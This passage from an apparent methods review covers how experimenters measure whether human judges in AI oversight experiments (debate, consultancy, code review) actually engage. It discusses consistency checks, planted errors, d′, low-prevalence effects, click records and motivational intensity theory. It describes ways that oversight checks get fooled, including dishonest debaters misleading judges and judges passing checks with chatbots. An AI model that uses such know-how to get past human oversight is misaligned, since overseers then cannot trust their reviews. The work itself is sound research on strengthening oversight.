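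Ghafouri and colleagues warn against treating inconsistency as laziness. People often answer questions on which they have no settled opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. The researchers classified 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to an identical PRISM reply. They attributed 25 to the lack of a real opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot and only four to confusion or inattention.

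Those numbers depend heavily on the researchers' judgment. They reason that nobody could have a real preference about a reply to "Hello", but someone clicking carelessly could easily have produced the same scores. They also point out that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, which is weak evidence because many inattentive people pass such checks.

Their comparison of differently worded requests is more persuasive. On the reactor requests, 24% of people gave the two versions ratings more than 30 points apart. On a pair about software security 22% did, but on a pair about the education of bank executives only 5% did. Largely the same people rated all three pairs, so a fixed group of careless raters can't easily explain the difference. The raters may have lacked the technical knowledge to judge the first two pairs, though even a careless rater could see at a glance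 that the bank questions were harmless.

A judge who can't tell which side is right may give different verdicts on the same item even after working hard both times. Because oversight items usually have a right answer, being unable to tell is the closest equivalent to having no settled opinion. If the judge also reports about 50% confidence, the change probably reflects honest uncertainty. A switch between two confident verdicts is more likely to indicate low effort, although the judge may have noticed something new.

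Highly consistent verdicts do not guarantee effort, because a judge can reach them by following a careless rule, such as siding with the more confident debater.

Collecting enough repeats is also hard. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and giving each person 15 to 20 repeats. Each judge would then need to judge roughly 190 to 400 items, which is unrealistic for long debates. A study with 400 judges could instead give each judge one repeat and estimate the whole group's consistency to within about four percentage points.

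Some researchers remove people who are unusually inconsistent compared with the rest. *XPASS-Vis* (2026), a dataset of ratings of how attractive images and videos are, flagged annotators whose average error on repeated items was more than 2.5 standard deviations above the group's average. This rule, together with rules about fast and near-constant answers, reduced the group from 145 to 129. As with response times, a cut-off based on the group will miss carelessness that most of the group shares.

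### Unusual patterns and unpopular verdicts

Other indices look for an odd combination of answers. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far a person's answers are from the average, while allowing for how the answers usually vary together:

D² = (y − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (y − μ),

where y is the person's list of answers, μ is the list of average answers, and Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances. A judge gets a high score for answering differently on two items that nearly everyone answers alike. All the judges must see the same items, and the study needs more judges than items. The 19 judges employed by Michael and colleagues would have been too few for a set of 20 questions.

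Person-fit indices ask whether someone's right and wrong answers make sense given the difficulty of the items. The simplest version counts Guttman errors, which are pairs of items where the person got the easier one wrong and the harder one right. For someone with r right answers out of n,

normed Guttman errors = errors / [r × (n − r)].

Suppose a judge gets two of five items right. If they are the two easiest, the score is 0. If they are the two hardest, the judge has made all six possible errors, each a pair in which the easier item is wrong and the harder one is right, and the score is 1. Judges who guess average 0.5. Judges who copy an AI can go undetected, because their pattern of answers looks normal if the AI fails on the same items that people find hard.

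Goldammer and colleagues recommend both kinds of index. In one of their studies, the Mahalanobis distance correctly flagged 53% of partially careless people and wrongly flagged 5% of careful ones. But they calculated the average from the answers of careful respondents, whom an ordinary experimenter can't identify in advance. If the average is calculated from careless people's answers, the index may flag the careful ones.

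Schroeders, Schmidt and Gnambs (2021), in *Detecting Careless Responding in Survey Data Using Stochastic Gradient Boosting*, got much worse results with people they had told to answer carelessly. In test samples where 10% of people were careless, six traditional indices caught between 11% and 38% of them. Only 12–19% of the people flagged were careless, compared with 10% if people had been flagged at random. *Understanding when mixture models effectively identify careless responding* notes that each index detects only one type of carelessness, so combining them may help, but no combination of these indices is good enough to justify refusing to pay a judge.

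An unusual pattern of verdicts may also mean that the judge understood the task differently. *Toward Scalable Audio Description Quality Control* (2026) used person-fit statistics on ratings of video descriptions and interpreted poor fit as a sign that raters had understood or applied the criteria inconsistently. In an oversight experiment, a judge who knows the subject of a hard debate could also produce an unusual pattern.

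Disagreement with other judges is an especially poor sign of low effort on hard items. If a persuasive but dishonest debater leaves only 40% of careful judges with the right answer, a judge who gets it right will agree with 40% of the others, while one who flips a coin will agree with 50% on average. Removing judges who disagree with the majority would therefore remove those who answered correctly. Khan and colleagues selected their judges partly on agreement, so they ran this risk on any question that misled most people.

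Judges may legitimately disagree on questions of value. In PluriHarms, people disagreed most about requests in the middle and upper part of the harm scale, and some of the disagreement was related to their education, politics and experience of online abuse. *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* (D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth, 2026) examines AI training from human ratings as survey research. It criticises developers for filtering out or collapsing disagreement, and argues that the process falls short of survey standards for defining what it measures and combining people's answers. In oversight experiments, agreement is a reasonable check of effort on easy items with known answers, because most judges who try will reach the same verdict.

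### Written reasons

Judges in many studies already write a short reason for each verdict. An experimenter can count the words in each reason, look for reasons a judge repeats, and find the longest run of words copied from the debate. *Whose Assessment of Distress?* (2026), a study in which people labelled posts about well-being, flagged participants who selected and copied a post's text, mainly because this could mean they were using a chatbot.

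Careful judges can give short or copied reasons. "The second quotation shows he took the bribe" may be enough to explain a verdict, and a good judge might copy the decisive quotation. It is more worrying if a judge repeats a debater's conclusion without mentioning any evidence, or writes "more convincing argument" after every debate. A long reason isn't necessarily a sign of more effort, since a chatbot can write one in seconds.

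A more direct test is whether the reason fits the debate. The experimenter can remove the names, show each reason to a reader alongside four debates on similar questions, and ask which debate it came from. If readers do no better than the 25% expected from guessing with a particular judge's reasons, those reasons contain almost nothing specific to the debates. If they do much better, the judge probably took in at least some of the material. A copied sentence would also pass this test, so the experimenter should exclude copied passages first.

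## Planted errors and records of what judges inspected

A written reason can show that a judge took in part of a debate, but not whether the judge would have noticed something wrong with it. Experimenters can test this by planting known mistakes in the material and checking whether the judge catches them. This usually requires the judge to read a passage and compare it with something else, which is much closer to the real work of judging than following an instruction to choose "slightly disagree".

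### Choosing errors and placing them

In the debate about the pilot who abandoned his ship, an easy error might be a debater's claim that he fled alone, placed directly below a quotation in which he leaves with two of the crew. Anyone who reads both lines attentively can see the contradiction. A harder error might be a claim that the pilot made his bargain before leaving. To catch it, a judge has to combine two quotations from different scenes, which together show that he made the bargain afterwards.

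A judge who misses the easy error probably didn't read that part of the debate. Missing the harder one is weaker evidence of low effort, because the judge may have tried and failed to work out the order of events. Experimenters therefore need to plant both kinds. If judges catch nearly all the easy errors and few of the hard ones, they probably read the debate but lacked the skill to evaluate it.

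A small change in the size of a planted error can make a large difference to how often judges catch it. *EduPanel* (2026) planted wrong scores among an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and asked experts how far they agreed with each score. The experts caught 29% of the planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off.

It is hard to predict which errors people will notice. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the proportion of people who found and fixed a planted programming defect ranged from 8% to 75% across six tasks, and the pilot hadn't revealed this spread. Experimenters should calibrate planted errors on motivated pilot judges who have no time limit, for example by telling them that errors exist and paying for each one they find. An error meant to be easy is worth keeping only if nearly all of these judges catch it. Even if 20 out of 20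 do, the 95% confidence interval for the true detection rate extends down to about 84%.

Experimenters should plant errors in passages that a diligent judge has reason to read. Spillner and colleagues hid their check in an explanation that agreed with what participants already believed, and most people sensibly skipped it. But an error in an important passage can also change the verdict, because a careful judge may side against an honest debater who appears to misquote the story. Experimenters should therefore measure the protocol's accuracy on separate items without planted errors.

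In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulty of getting an AI system to make mistakes on purpose. They work for an institute that is developing a commercial test of how well people use AI. When they instructed their model to state a falsehood about the candidate's materials, it refused all five times, and sometimes explained why, which gave away the trap. They now use code to insert errors after the model has replied, either by adding claims that the source doesn't support or by removing relevant information.

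Omissions may be harder to notice than other errors, but the evidence for this comes mainly from AI reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system caught 71, and together they caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. People may differ from AI systems. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians caught omissions about as often as factual errors, between a quarter and a third of each.

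An omission is a poor choice for a planted error meant to be easy to catch in a debate, because a judge who can't see the full story may have no way of knowing that anything is missing.

Experimenters can take some errors from existing datasets instead of writing them all. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) provides five datasets built for oversight experiments, covering medicine, mathematics, science, coding and the constructed language Lojban. They contain long solutions, some correct and some flawed, with expert notes on where the errors are.

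Judges who secretly use a chatbot can catch planted errors without paying attention, just as they can pass attention checks. When Peh and colleagues gave their model a draft containing errors together with the source, it corrected every error in all 15 runs.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

A judge who rejects everything catches every planted error. Experimenters therefore need to know how often judges reject sound items as well as how often they catch errors:

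hit rate = errors rejected / all planted errors

false-alarm rate = sound items rejected / all sound items.

An item can be an AI answer or a single claim in a debate. In a debate, the dishonest side may make false claims of its own, so the experimenter has to check the supposedly sound claims first. Otherwise, a judge's correct detection of a falsehood would be counted as a false alarm. Peh and colleagues also recommend including true but surprising statements, because these reveal judges who reject anything that looks odd.

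Signal detection theory combines the two rates into a measure of how well a person distinguishes errors from sound items, called d′ ("d-prime"), and a measure of how reluctant they are to reject anything, called the criterion, c:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2.

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.8) is 0.84. The table applies these formulas to four judges who each see 10 planted errors and 40 sound items.

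| Judge | Errors caught | Sound items rejected | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 8 of 10 | 2 of 40 | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| Suspicious | 8 of 10 | 28 of 40 | 0.3 | −0.7 |
| Rarely rejects | 3 of 10 | 1 of 40 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Flips a coin | 5 of 10 | 20 of 40 | 0 | 0 |

For the careful judge, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.64), or about 2.5. The suspicious judge catches as many errors, but with 28 false alarms d′ is 0.84 − 0.52, or about 0.3. The judge who rarely rejects anything catches far fewer errors than the suspicious judge but is much better at telling errors from sound items.

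The formula can't be used when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common solution is to replace 0 with 1/(2N) and 1 with 1 − 1/(2N), where N is the number of items behind the rate. This can produce misleading results when there are more sound items than errors. A judge who accepts all 50 items has shown no ability to tell errors from sound items, but the correction changes the two rates to 0.05 and 0.0125, which gives a d′ of about 0.6, twice that of the suspicious judge. Experimenters should report separately on judges who accept or reject everything.

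A judge can also reject a flawed item for the wrong reason. The suspicious judge rejects 70% of sound items, so most of the eight hits could be accidents. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of language models as overseers, therefore counts "right-reason hits", in which the overseer rejects the item and names the rule it broke. A debate judge could similarly click on the claim that seems wrong.

The click that judges use to report an error should be separate from their verdict. The experts in *EduPanel* had a hit rate of 44% and a false-alarm rate of 10% (a d′ of about 1.1), but they revised their own ratings in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% without one. Revisions alone would have made the experts seem almost unable to recognise errors.

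Experimenters can also use easy errors to estimate e, the share of verdicts that are engaged. Suppose that engaged judges catch easy errors at the rate h measured in the pilot, and that disengaged judges reject planted and sound items equally often, at a rate f. Then

e = (hit rate − f) / (h − f).

If pilot judges caught 97% of the easy errors, judges in the main study catch 78%, and f is about 5%, then e is 0.73 / 0.92, or about 79%. This estimate is rough. Pilot judges who know they are looking for errors will catch more than equally engaged judges who don't, which would make the estimate too low.

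### How many errors to plant

Ten planted errors are too few to measure one judge well. The Wilson method, a standard way to calculate a confidence interval for a proportion, gives

[p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n),

where p is the observed proportion, n is the number of errors, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.8 and n = 10, this is (0.992 ± 0.314) / 1.384, so the judge's true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. Even if the false-alarm rate were known to be exactly 5%, d′ could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 3.2. To measure a hit rate near 80% to within ten points, the experimenter would need about 60 errors per judge, which is impractical for long debates.

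Groups are much easier to measure. If two protocols have 200 judges each, and every judge sees two planted errors, there are 400 chances to catch an error under each protocol. With hit rates near 80%, the experimenter could estimate the difference between the protocols to within about six points. The margin would be wider in practice because each judge's two verdicts are not independent.

The number of different errors also matters. After allowing for chance, the success rates for the six defects in *Looks Fine to Me* had a standard deviation of roughly 19 points. An average over six such defects, used to estimate the success rate for similar defects in general, would have a standard error of about eight points, however many people attempted each one. Using the same errors under both protocols removes most of this uncertainty from the comparison between them, but not from the claim that judges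 "catch 39% of errors".

Some summaries of judges' performance depend heavily on how many errors the experimenter planted. In the study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. A physician who caught three quarters of such errors would still have a 68% chance of missing at least one of the four, so the proportion of errors caught is a fairer summary.

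### How often errors should appear

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites an artificial baggage screening task in which the miss rate rose four-fold when the proportion of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, with an average shift in criterion of 1.80 standard deviations. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d′) did not change significantly. The shift was larger when people learned after every trial whether they had been right. Smaller studies tended to report larger shifts, so publication bias may have inflated the average.

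Even a fully engaged judge should catch fewer errors when they are rare. Peh and colleagues give the rule for choosing the best threshold, which says how many times more likely the evidence should be under "error" than under "sound" before the judge rejects an item. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, the rule reduces to

threshold = share of sound items / share of errors.

When half the items contain errors, the threshold is 1, and a judge with a d′ of 2 catches 84% of the errors and rejects 16% of the sound items. When only a tenth contain errors, the threshold is 9, and the same judge should catch only 46% of the errors and reject 2% of the sound items. The hit rate falls by almost half even though the judge's ability and effort have not changed.

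Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. The students knew what proportion of the cells were cancerous. When it was 10%, they missed 51% of the cancerous cells, and when it was 90%, they wrongly flagged more than half of the healthy ones.

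But some of the misses may come from lower effort. A leading account of visual search includes a second threshold, how long people look before giving up, and people who rarely find anything may stop sooner. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* found that people missed more targets when targets were rare but didn't make fewer false alarms. A change in the rejection threshold alone should have reduced false alarms too. However, false alarms were uncommon in all its experiments, so they had little room to fall.

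Planting errors more often makes judges more willing to reject what they inspect. Epping and colleagues tested this with 290 people on a medical labelling platform, where a fifth of the images that needed labels showed cancerous cells. They mixed in images with known answers to give people feedback. When half of the images with known answers were cancerous instead of a fifth, people missed fewer cancerous cells among the unlabelled images but raised more false alarms. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier attempt to reduce misses in seven ways. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback reduced misses, and they also increased false alarms.

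Frequent planted errors in an oversight experiment can change the results on the other items. Judges who have just caught three mistakes will distrust the AI more than they would in ordinary use, where most of its answers may be sound. This could make a protocol look better at stopping bad answers and worse at letting good ones through.

A reasonable approach is to plant one or two errors per 20 verdicts, give no feedback until the end, and keep the rate the same under every protocol. As with attention checks, experimenters can leave the errors out for a random group of judges to see whether planting them affects the results. The concern that planted errors make judges more suspicious is smaller in a consultancy where the adviser is wrong half the time, since judges there already have good reason to be suspicious.

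### What 36 programmers did with hidden defects

*Looks Fine to Me* tracked what people did between receiving flawed work and approving it. The researchers gave 36 people six short Python tasks each, in two rounds of three, and an AI agent wrote the code. In each round, one program was correct, one failed the automatic checks with a comment that explained the problem, and one passed the checks despite a "silent" defect. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions. The study yielded 71 silent-defect tasks with a usable result.

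In one task, the agent had to add up gym members' charges and refunds. It had a silent defect: it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not have revealed this, but testing a charge with an equal refund would have, because the total should have been zero.

The researchers distinguish three kinds of oversight. Perceived oversight is how confident and thorough people say they were. Behavioral oversight is what they visibly did to check the work, such as rereading the requirements or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they found and fixed the defect. The table shows how far people got on the 71 tasks.

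| Stage | Tasks | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Made any check beyond the compulsory one | 65 | 92% |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 49% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 42% |
| Fixed the defect | 28 | 39% |

Two of the 28 fixes came from outside this sequence, so 26 of the 30 people who recognised a defect this way went on to fix it.

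The largest drop was between the number of tasks in which people checked anything and the number in which they checked something relevant to the defect. In 23 tasks, people made only generic checks, such as rerunning an existing example or asking the agent to check its own code. In five tasks, they examined a plausible risk unrelated to the defect, and in another five they produced output that exposed the defect but didn't realise what it meant.

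People made at least one extra check in 37 of the 43 tasks they failed, so a measure based only on whether someone had checked the work would have passed 86% of the failures. Generic checking is also common outside the laboratory. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers and found that some treated passing tests as a guarantee that code was correct.

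Success also rose with skill. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. These were hard errors in the sense used above, so a low success rate doesn't show that people weren't trying.

### Which records went with success

People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on silent-defect tasks when they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Some of this difference comes from the extra work that follows finding a defect. Someone who notices that refunds are missing has to correct the code and test it again, while someone who notices nothing can move on. The difference is therefore weaker support for using time as a measure of effort than it first appears. A better comparison would stop timing when the person first produces evidence of the defect.

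Tasks that took longer didn't always have higher success rates either. People spent an average of 6.1 minutes on the refund task and solved it 75% of the time, but they spent 8.7 minutes on a task about overlapping class times and solved it 8% of the time.

Confidence was almost useless as a sign of success. People rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the defect or failed to fix it. Seeing their first-round results did not significantly improve their calibration in the second round.

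Ratings of thoroughness were more informative, but only for comparing the same person's work across tasks. When people rated themselves as more thorough than usual on a task, they had typically spent longer on it and run the code more often. But people who generally gave themselves high ratings didn't spend more time or run more tests than people who gave themselves low ones. The sixteen people who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves 0.93 points higher, on average, on the one they caught. They gave these ratings after finishing the task, so they may have thought they had been thorough because they found the defect.

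In the keyboard and mouse records, the clearest sign of success was time spent not typing. People spent 62% of the time not typing when they fixed the defect, compared with 43% when they didn't. Typing speed, deletions and mouse movement did not distinguish successful tasks from unsuccessful ones. Combining these shares with the average times gives about 6.7 minutes without typing in successful tasks and 2.5 minutes in unsuccessful ones. The time spent typing differed by less than a minute.

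Measuring active time by keystrokes could therefore have removed most of the difference between success and failure. The pauses probably included reading and thinking, but there is no way to confirm this from the logs. One or two of the 21 keyboard and mouse measures would probably differ by chance, but this difference was large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The participants also wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze. Across all the silent-defect tasks, those who fixed the defect made fewer fixations (pauses of the gaze on one point) than those who didn't, at 147 a minute against 167. But the 16 people who succeeded once and failed once made about seven more fixations a minute in the successful task, so the first result may have mostly reflected differences between people. After the researchers adjusted for factors such as task duration, the relationship within individuals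 was too uncertain to be useful.

Heart and breathing measures from a watch did not reliably distinguish successful tasks from unsuccessful ones, or flawed code from correct code. They mainly showed people becoming calmer as the session went on. Averages over a whole task could have hidden brief changes, so these results don't rule out a more precise measure, but there is currently little reason to put sensors on debate judges.

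### How wariness changed between tasks

The success rate rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. People made extra checks about as often in both rounds (in about 92% and 91% of tasks), but they used them better in the second, and the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%. Between rounds, they had seen which of their first three solutions had failed. One participant said this made them think "there might be a trap in the questions" and check more thoroughly. Practice may also have helped, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of suspicion.

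People's wariness after seeing a program fail may fade quickly. They fixed a silent defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came immediately after a program that visibly failed, but in 1 of 11 when a correct program came in between. The second figure comes from six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If it holds up, the order of items can affect hit rates as much as the protocol does, and experimenters should randomise where planted errors appear instead of putting them all after an obvious failure.

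The study's measure of effective oversight counts only the defects that people found and fixed, so it doesn't show whether some of the second-round improvement came with more false alarms. A debate experiment should also record how often judges object to sound material.

### Accepting suggestions and failing checks

Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *To Tab or Not to Tab*, planted errors in Clover, a tool that suggests one line of code at a time. Fifty-five students in a university programming course had an hour to solve a standard exercise. Now and then, Clover suggested a line that didn't fit what the student was doing, such as one that made a counter go down when it should go up. Students didn't know about the planted errors in advance. A student failed the check by accepting one of these lines without immediately changing or deleting it.

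The researchers measured dwell time, the time between a suggestion appearing and the student's next action. Students with longer average dwell times failed somewhat fewer checks, but the correlation was weak (−0.26) and, with 55 students, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. Like other measures of time, dwell time also includes distraction. It averaged 12.2 seconds for a single line of code, far longer than it takes to read one.

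Longer dwell times also went with slightly fewer tests passed on the exercise (correlation −0.17). The paper's discussion reports the opposite, a slight improvement in performance. The correlation is too weak to support a conclusion in either direction.

How often students accepted suggestions with the tab key correlated much more strongly, at 0.73, with how often they failed the checks. Hutchison and colleagues interpret frequent acceptance as a possible sign of reduced engagement. But the correlation is partly automatic, because students fail a check by accepting a planted suggestion, and planted suggestions also count towards the acceptance rate. If three students accepted 10%, 50% and 90% of suggestions at random without reading them, they would fail about the same percentages of the checks, and the correlation would be nearly perfect even though all three were equally inattentive.

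A better test would compare each student's acceptance rates for ordinary and planted suggestions, just as experimenters can compare how often judges agree with an AI when it is right and when it is wrong.

### A record for debate judges

Debate experimenters can adapt the stages in *Looks Fine to Me*. Before the experiment, a few careful readers mark the passages that settle each question. The interface then records what each judge does with those passages.

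| Question | What to record | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Which passages did the judge open? | Each speech and quotation opened, with times | Whether the judge read it |
| Which claims did the judge check against the source? | Each time the judge opens the passage behind a claim, and whether it is one that could settle the question | Whether the judge understood what it showed |
| Did the judge use them in the verdict? | The one or two passages that the judge selects as decisive, and a sentence on why | Whether the judge chose them afterwards to justify a guess |

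Suppose a debater misreads the pilot's bargain, and a quotation from a later scene exposes the mistake. One judge never opens the quotation, another opens it but doesn't compare it with the debater's claim, and a third compares them but wrongly concludes that they agree. All three give the same wrong verdict, but the record suggests low effort only for the first. The third evidently made an effort. The second is harder to classify, though the written sentence may help.

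To collect this record, the interface has to hide each source passage until the judge clicks on it. The extra clicks take little effort, but a tired judge may stop making them, so every protocol should use the same layout. The total number of clicks shouldn't be used as a score, because someone can open every passage without thinking, and many of the programmers similarly ran tests that couldn't have revealed the defect. Counting a judge's questions to a consultant would be no better, because longer conversations were associated with lower accuracy in Bowman and colleagues' data.

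Experimenters can test whether judges used a passage by changing it. In a debate written in advance, they could show a random half of the judges the decisive quotation and the other half a quotation of similar length that leaves the question open. If 75% of the first group and 55% of the second choose the right answer, the quotation changed the verdict for at least a fifth of the judges, allowing for sampling error. If the two groups do equally well, the judges may have ignored the quotation or found the same evidence elsewhere in the debate.

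## Testing whether a measure tracks effort or difficulty

A record of the passages a judge opened looks like better evidence of effort than time does, but experimenters should test it before relying on it. Checking whether judges who score higher on the measure are right more often doesn't show that it tracks effort, because ability and difficulty affect both the measure and accuracy.

Suppose every judge tries equally hard, but able judges are better at recognising which quotations are decisive. They open 80% of the decisive quotations and are right 85% of the time, while weaker judges open 50% and are right 65% of the time. Opening decisive quotations then correlates with accuracy even though effort is the same. Differences between debates can produce the same correlation if the hard ones bury the decisive quotation among many others.

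A sound measure of effort can also fail this test, because a judge who tries harder on a debate beyond their ability will read more and still reach the same wrong verdict.

### Varying stakes and difficulty separately

A pilot that varies effort and difficulty separately is more convincing. Half the judges, chosen at random, get ordinary pay, and the other half can also earn a large bonus for each correct verdict. Every judge sees a random selection of easy and hard debates. The bonus should apply only to questions where copying the AI wouldn't earn it.

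The hard debates should be about as long as the easy ones, since longer debates take more time to read at any level of effort. Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, avoided this problem by using logic puzzles about prescribing medicines to sick aliens. The hard puzzles needed more reasoning than the easy ones but had about as many lines, of about the same length. An experimenter could similarly write an easy and a hard version of the debate about the pilot. In both, two quotations would settle whether he made his bargain before abandoning ship. The easy version would give the dates, while in the hard version the judge would have to work them out from other events.

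Pay should vary between judges, because habits carry over from one pay condition to the next. In the first of their two experiments, Swaroop and colleagues had 159 people alternate between blocks with and without an on-screen timer. People who had worked against the timer stayed fast after it disappeared. Judges who have worked for a bonus might similarly stay careful without one.

The table shows what such a pilot might find. The numbers are invented.

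| Pay | Debates | Median time | Decisive quotations opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Easy | 4 minutes | 40% |
| Bonus | Easy | 6 minutes | 65% |
| Ordinary | Hard | 7 minutes | 40% |
| Bonus | Hard | 9 minutes | 65% |

Time rises with both the bonus and difficulty, so a judge might take longer because they are trying harder or because the debate is harder. Experimenters could still use time to compare effort between randomly assigned groups of judges on the same debates, but not between debates that differ in difficulty. The share of decisive quotations that judges opened rises only with the bonus, so it is the better candidate for comparing effort across levels of difficulty, at least within the range the pilot covered.

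If a measure rose with difficulty but not with the bonus, it would be unsuitable for measuring effort, provided that other measures showed the bonus had worked. If no measure responded to the bonus, the experimenter couldn't tell whether all the measures were bad or the bonus hadn't made anyone try harder. To help with this, the experimenter could ask a third group of judges to finish quickly without worrying about being right, much as Goldammer and colleagues told some participants to answer carelessly. A measure that doesn't distinguish even this group from the others is useless. Passing this test is weaker evidence than failing it, since people who rush on request may not behave like people who have lost interest.

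The pilot has to include every protocol in the main study, because a measure that responds to the bonus in debate may not respond to it in consultancy. It also needs a fair number of verdicts. If 60 judges each saw three easy and three hard debates under one protocol, the experimenter could estimate the bonus's effect on how often judges open quotations to within about ten percentage points, or somewhat less precisely because verdicts from the same judge are related. The margin of error for the difference in that effect between easy and hard debates would be twice as wide, and halving it would take four times as many verdicts.

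### How difficulty changes effort

In the table, opening quotations looks like a good measure partly because it doesn't change with difficulty. But effort itself may change with difficulty. According to motivational intensity theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm developed and Rex Wright later connected to measurements of the heart, people try not to waste effort. *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort* explains that they invest about as much as the task seems to demand, as long as success seems possible and worth the trouble. Beyond that point they give up, and effort drops sharply. In simplified form,

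effort = demand, if demand ≤ limit

effort ≈ 0, if demand > limit.

The limit is the most the person can do or the most that success is worth to them, whichever is lower. A bonus can raise only the second. Suppose the limit is 5 with ordinary pay and 8 with a bonus, on an invented scale. The theory then predicts these levels of effort:

| Pay | Easy debate (demand 3) | Hard debate (demand 6) | Nearly impossible debate (demand 9) |
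|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Bonus | 3 | 6 | 0 |

An experimenter who used only the easy and hard debates would find that judges stop trying on the hard ones under ordinary pay, but put in twice as much effort on them as on the easy ones under the bonus. If the experiment had only easy and nearly impossible debates, the bonus would seem to have no effect. Using all three levels shows that effort under the bonus rises and then collapses. It also helps separate measures of effort from measures of difficulty, because a measure of difficulty should keep rising as the debates get harder, while a measure of effort should eventually fall. In a real study the averages would change more gradually, since judges reach their limits at different points.

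The bonus makes no difference in the first column because an easy debate needs little effort. A measure that doesn't respond to the bonus on easy debates may still be sound. The exception in the theory is tasks of unclear difficulty, where the importance of success determines effort directly. *High‐Definition tDCS of the DLPFC* (2026), a study of brain stimulation, describes evidence that larger payments increase effort on such tasks. Judges starting an unfamiliar debate similarly don't know how hard it will be, so experimenters who want the bonus to affect easy debates too should mix the levels of difficulty and leave them unlabelled.

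The theory also makes "effort with difficulty held constant" hard to define. Judges who read the same debate can experience different levels of difficulty because some are better readers, or because their moods differ. *Affective Influences on the Intensity of Mental Effort* reviews experiments in which people in a sad mood put more effort than happy people into easy tasks and less into difficult ones, apparently because every task felt harder to them.

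A skilled judge who settles an easy debate with little effort isn't shirking. In an oversight experiment, it matters more whether judges did the work the debate required than how hard they tried. This is one reason to prefer a record of decisive quotations to a total of clicks or minutes.

More than 150 published studies with cardiovascular measures support the theory's basic predictions. *Effects of Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation on effort during a working-memory task* cites one by Richter and colleagues in which effort rose with difficulty and then dropped when the task became extremely difficult. The drop is less certain to appear in a debate, because judges have to notice that they are unlikely to succeed, and a persuasive but dishonest debater can make a nearly impossible question feel easy. Experimenters should ask judges how difficult each debate felt, as well as checking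 how often pilot judges answer correctly.

### What changes effort

A pilot of this kind needs something that reliably makes judges work harder. Some of the usual methods mainly make them take longer.

| Method | Effect on time | Effect on the quality of work |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for correct answers | Longer in one large experiment | Small or no gain on reasoning problems; mixed results with AI advice |
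| Request for commitment | Fewer very fast answers in one experiment, no lasting change in another | Better answers from graduates in one, no benefit in the other |
| Warning after a fast answer | Longer | No overall gain in accuracy |
| Forced viewing time | Longer by design | Needs a separate test |
| Time pressure | Much shorter | More agreement with an AI's bad answers |
| Verdict before the AI's answer | Longer under time pressure | Less agreement with an AI's bad answers under time pressure |

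In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2021) tested whether higher pay improves performance. They gave 1,236 university students in Nairobi problems that often produce errors such as anchoring, which means relying too heavily on a number seen earlier. They offered students no bonus, a standard bonus or one a hundred times larger, which exceeded a month's income. Students offered the largest bonus took 40% longer, but performed only slightly better or no better at all. Enke and colleagues treat time as a proxy for effort, but some of the extra time may have been hesitation because so much money was involved. *Incentives*, which summarises the experiment, quotes its explanation that on some problems people lack "conceptual problem solving skills". If so, the students could have tried harder without becoming more accurate.

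Money has had mixed effects on people who work with AI. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people relied less on wrong AI answers when they could earn a larger bonus. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people asked for AI advice less often when money was at stake, and where advice was available, the stakes also made their answers more accurate. That fits with people doing more of the work themselves.

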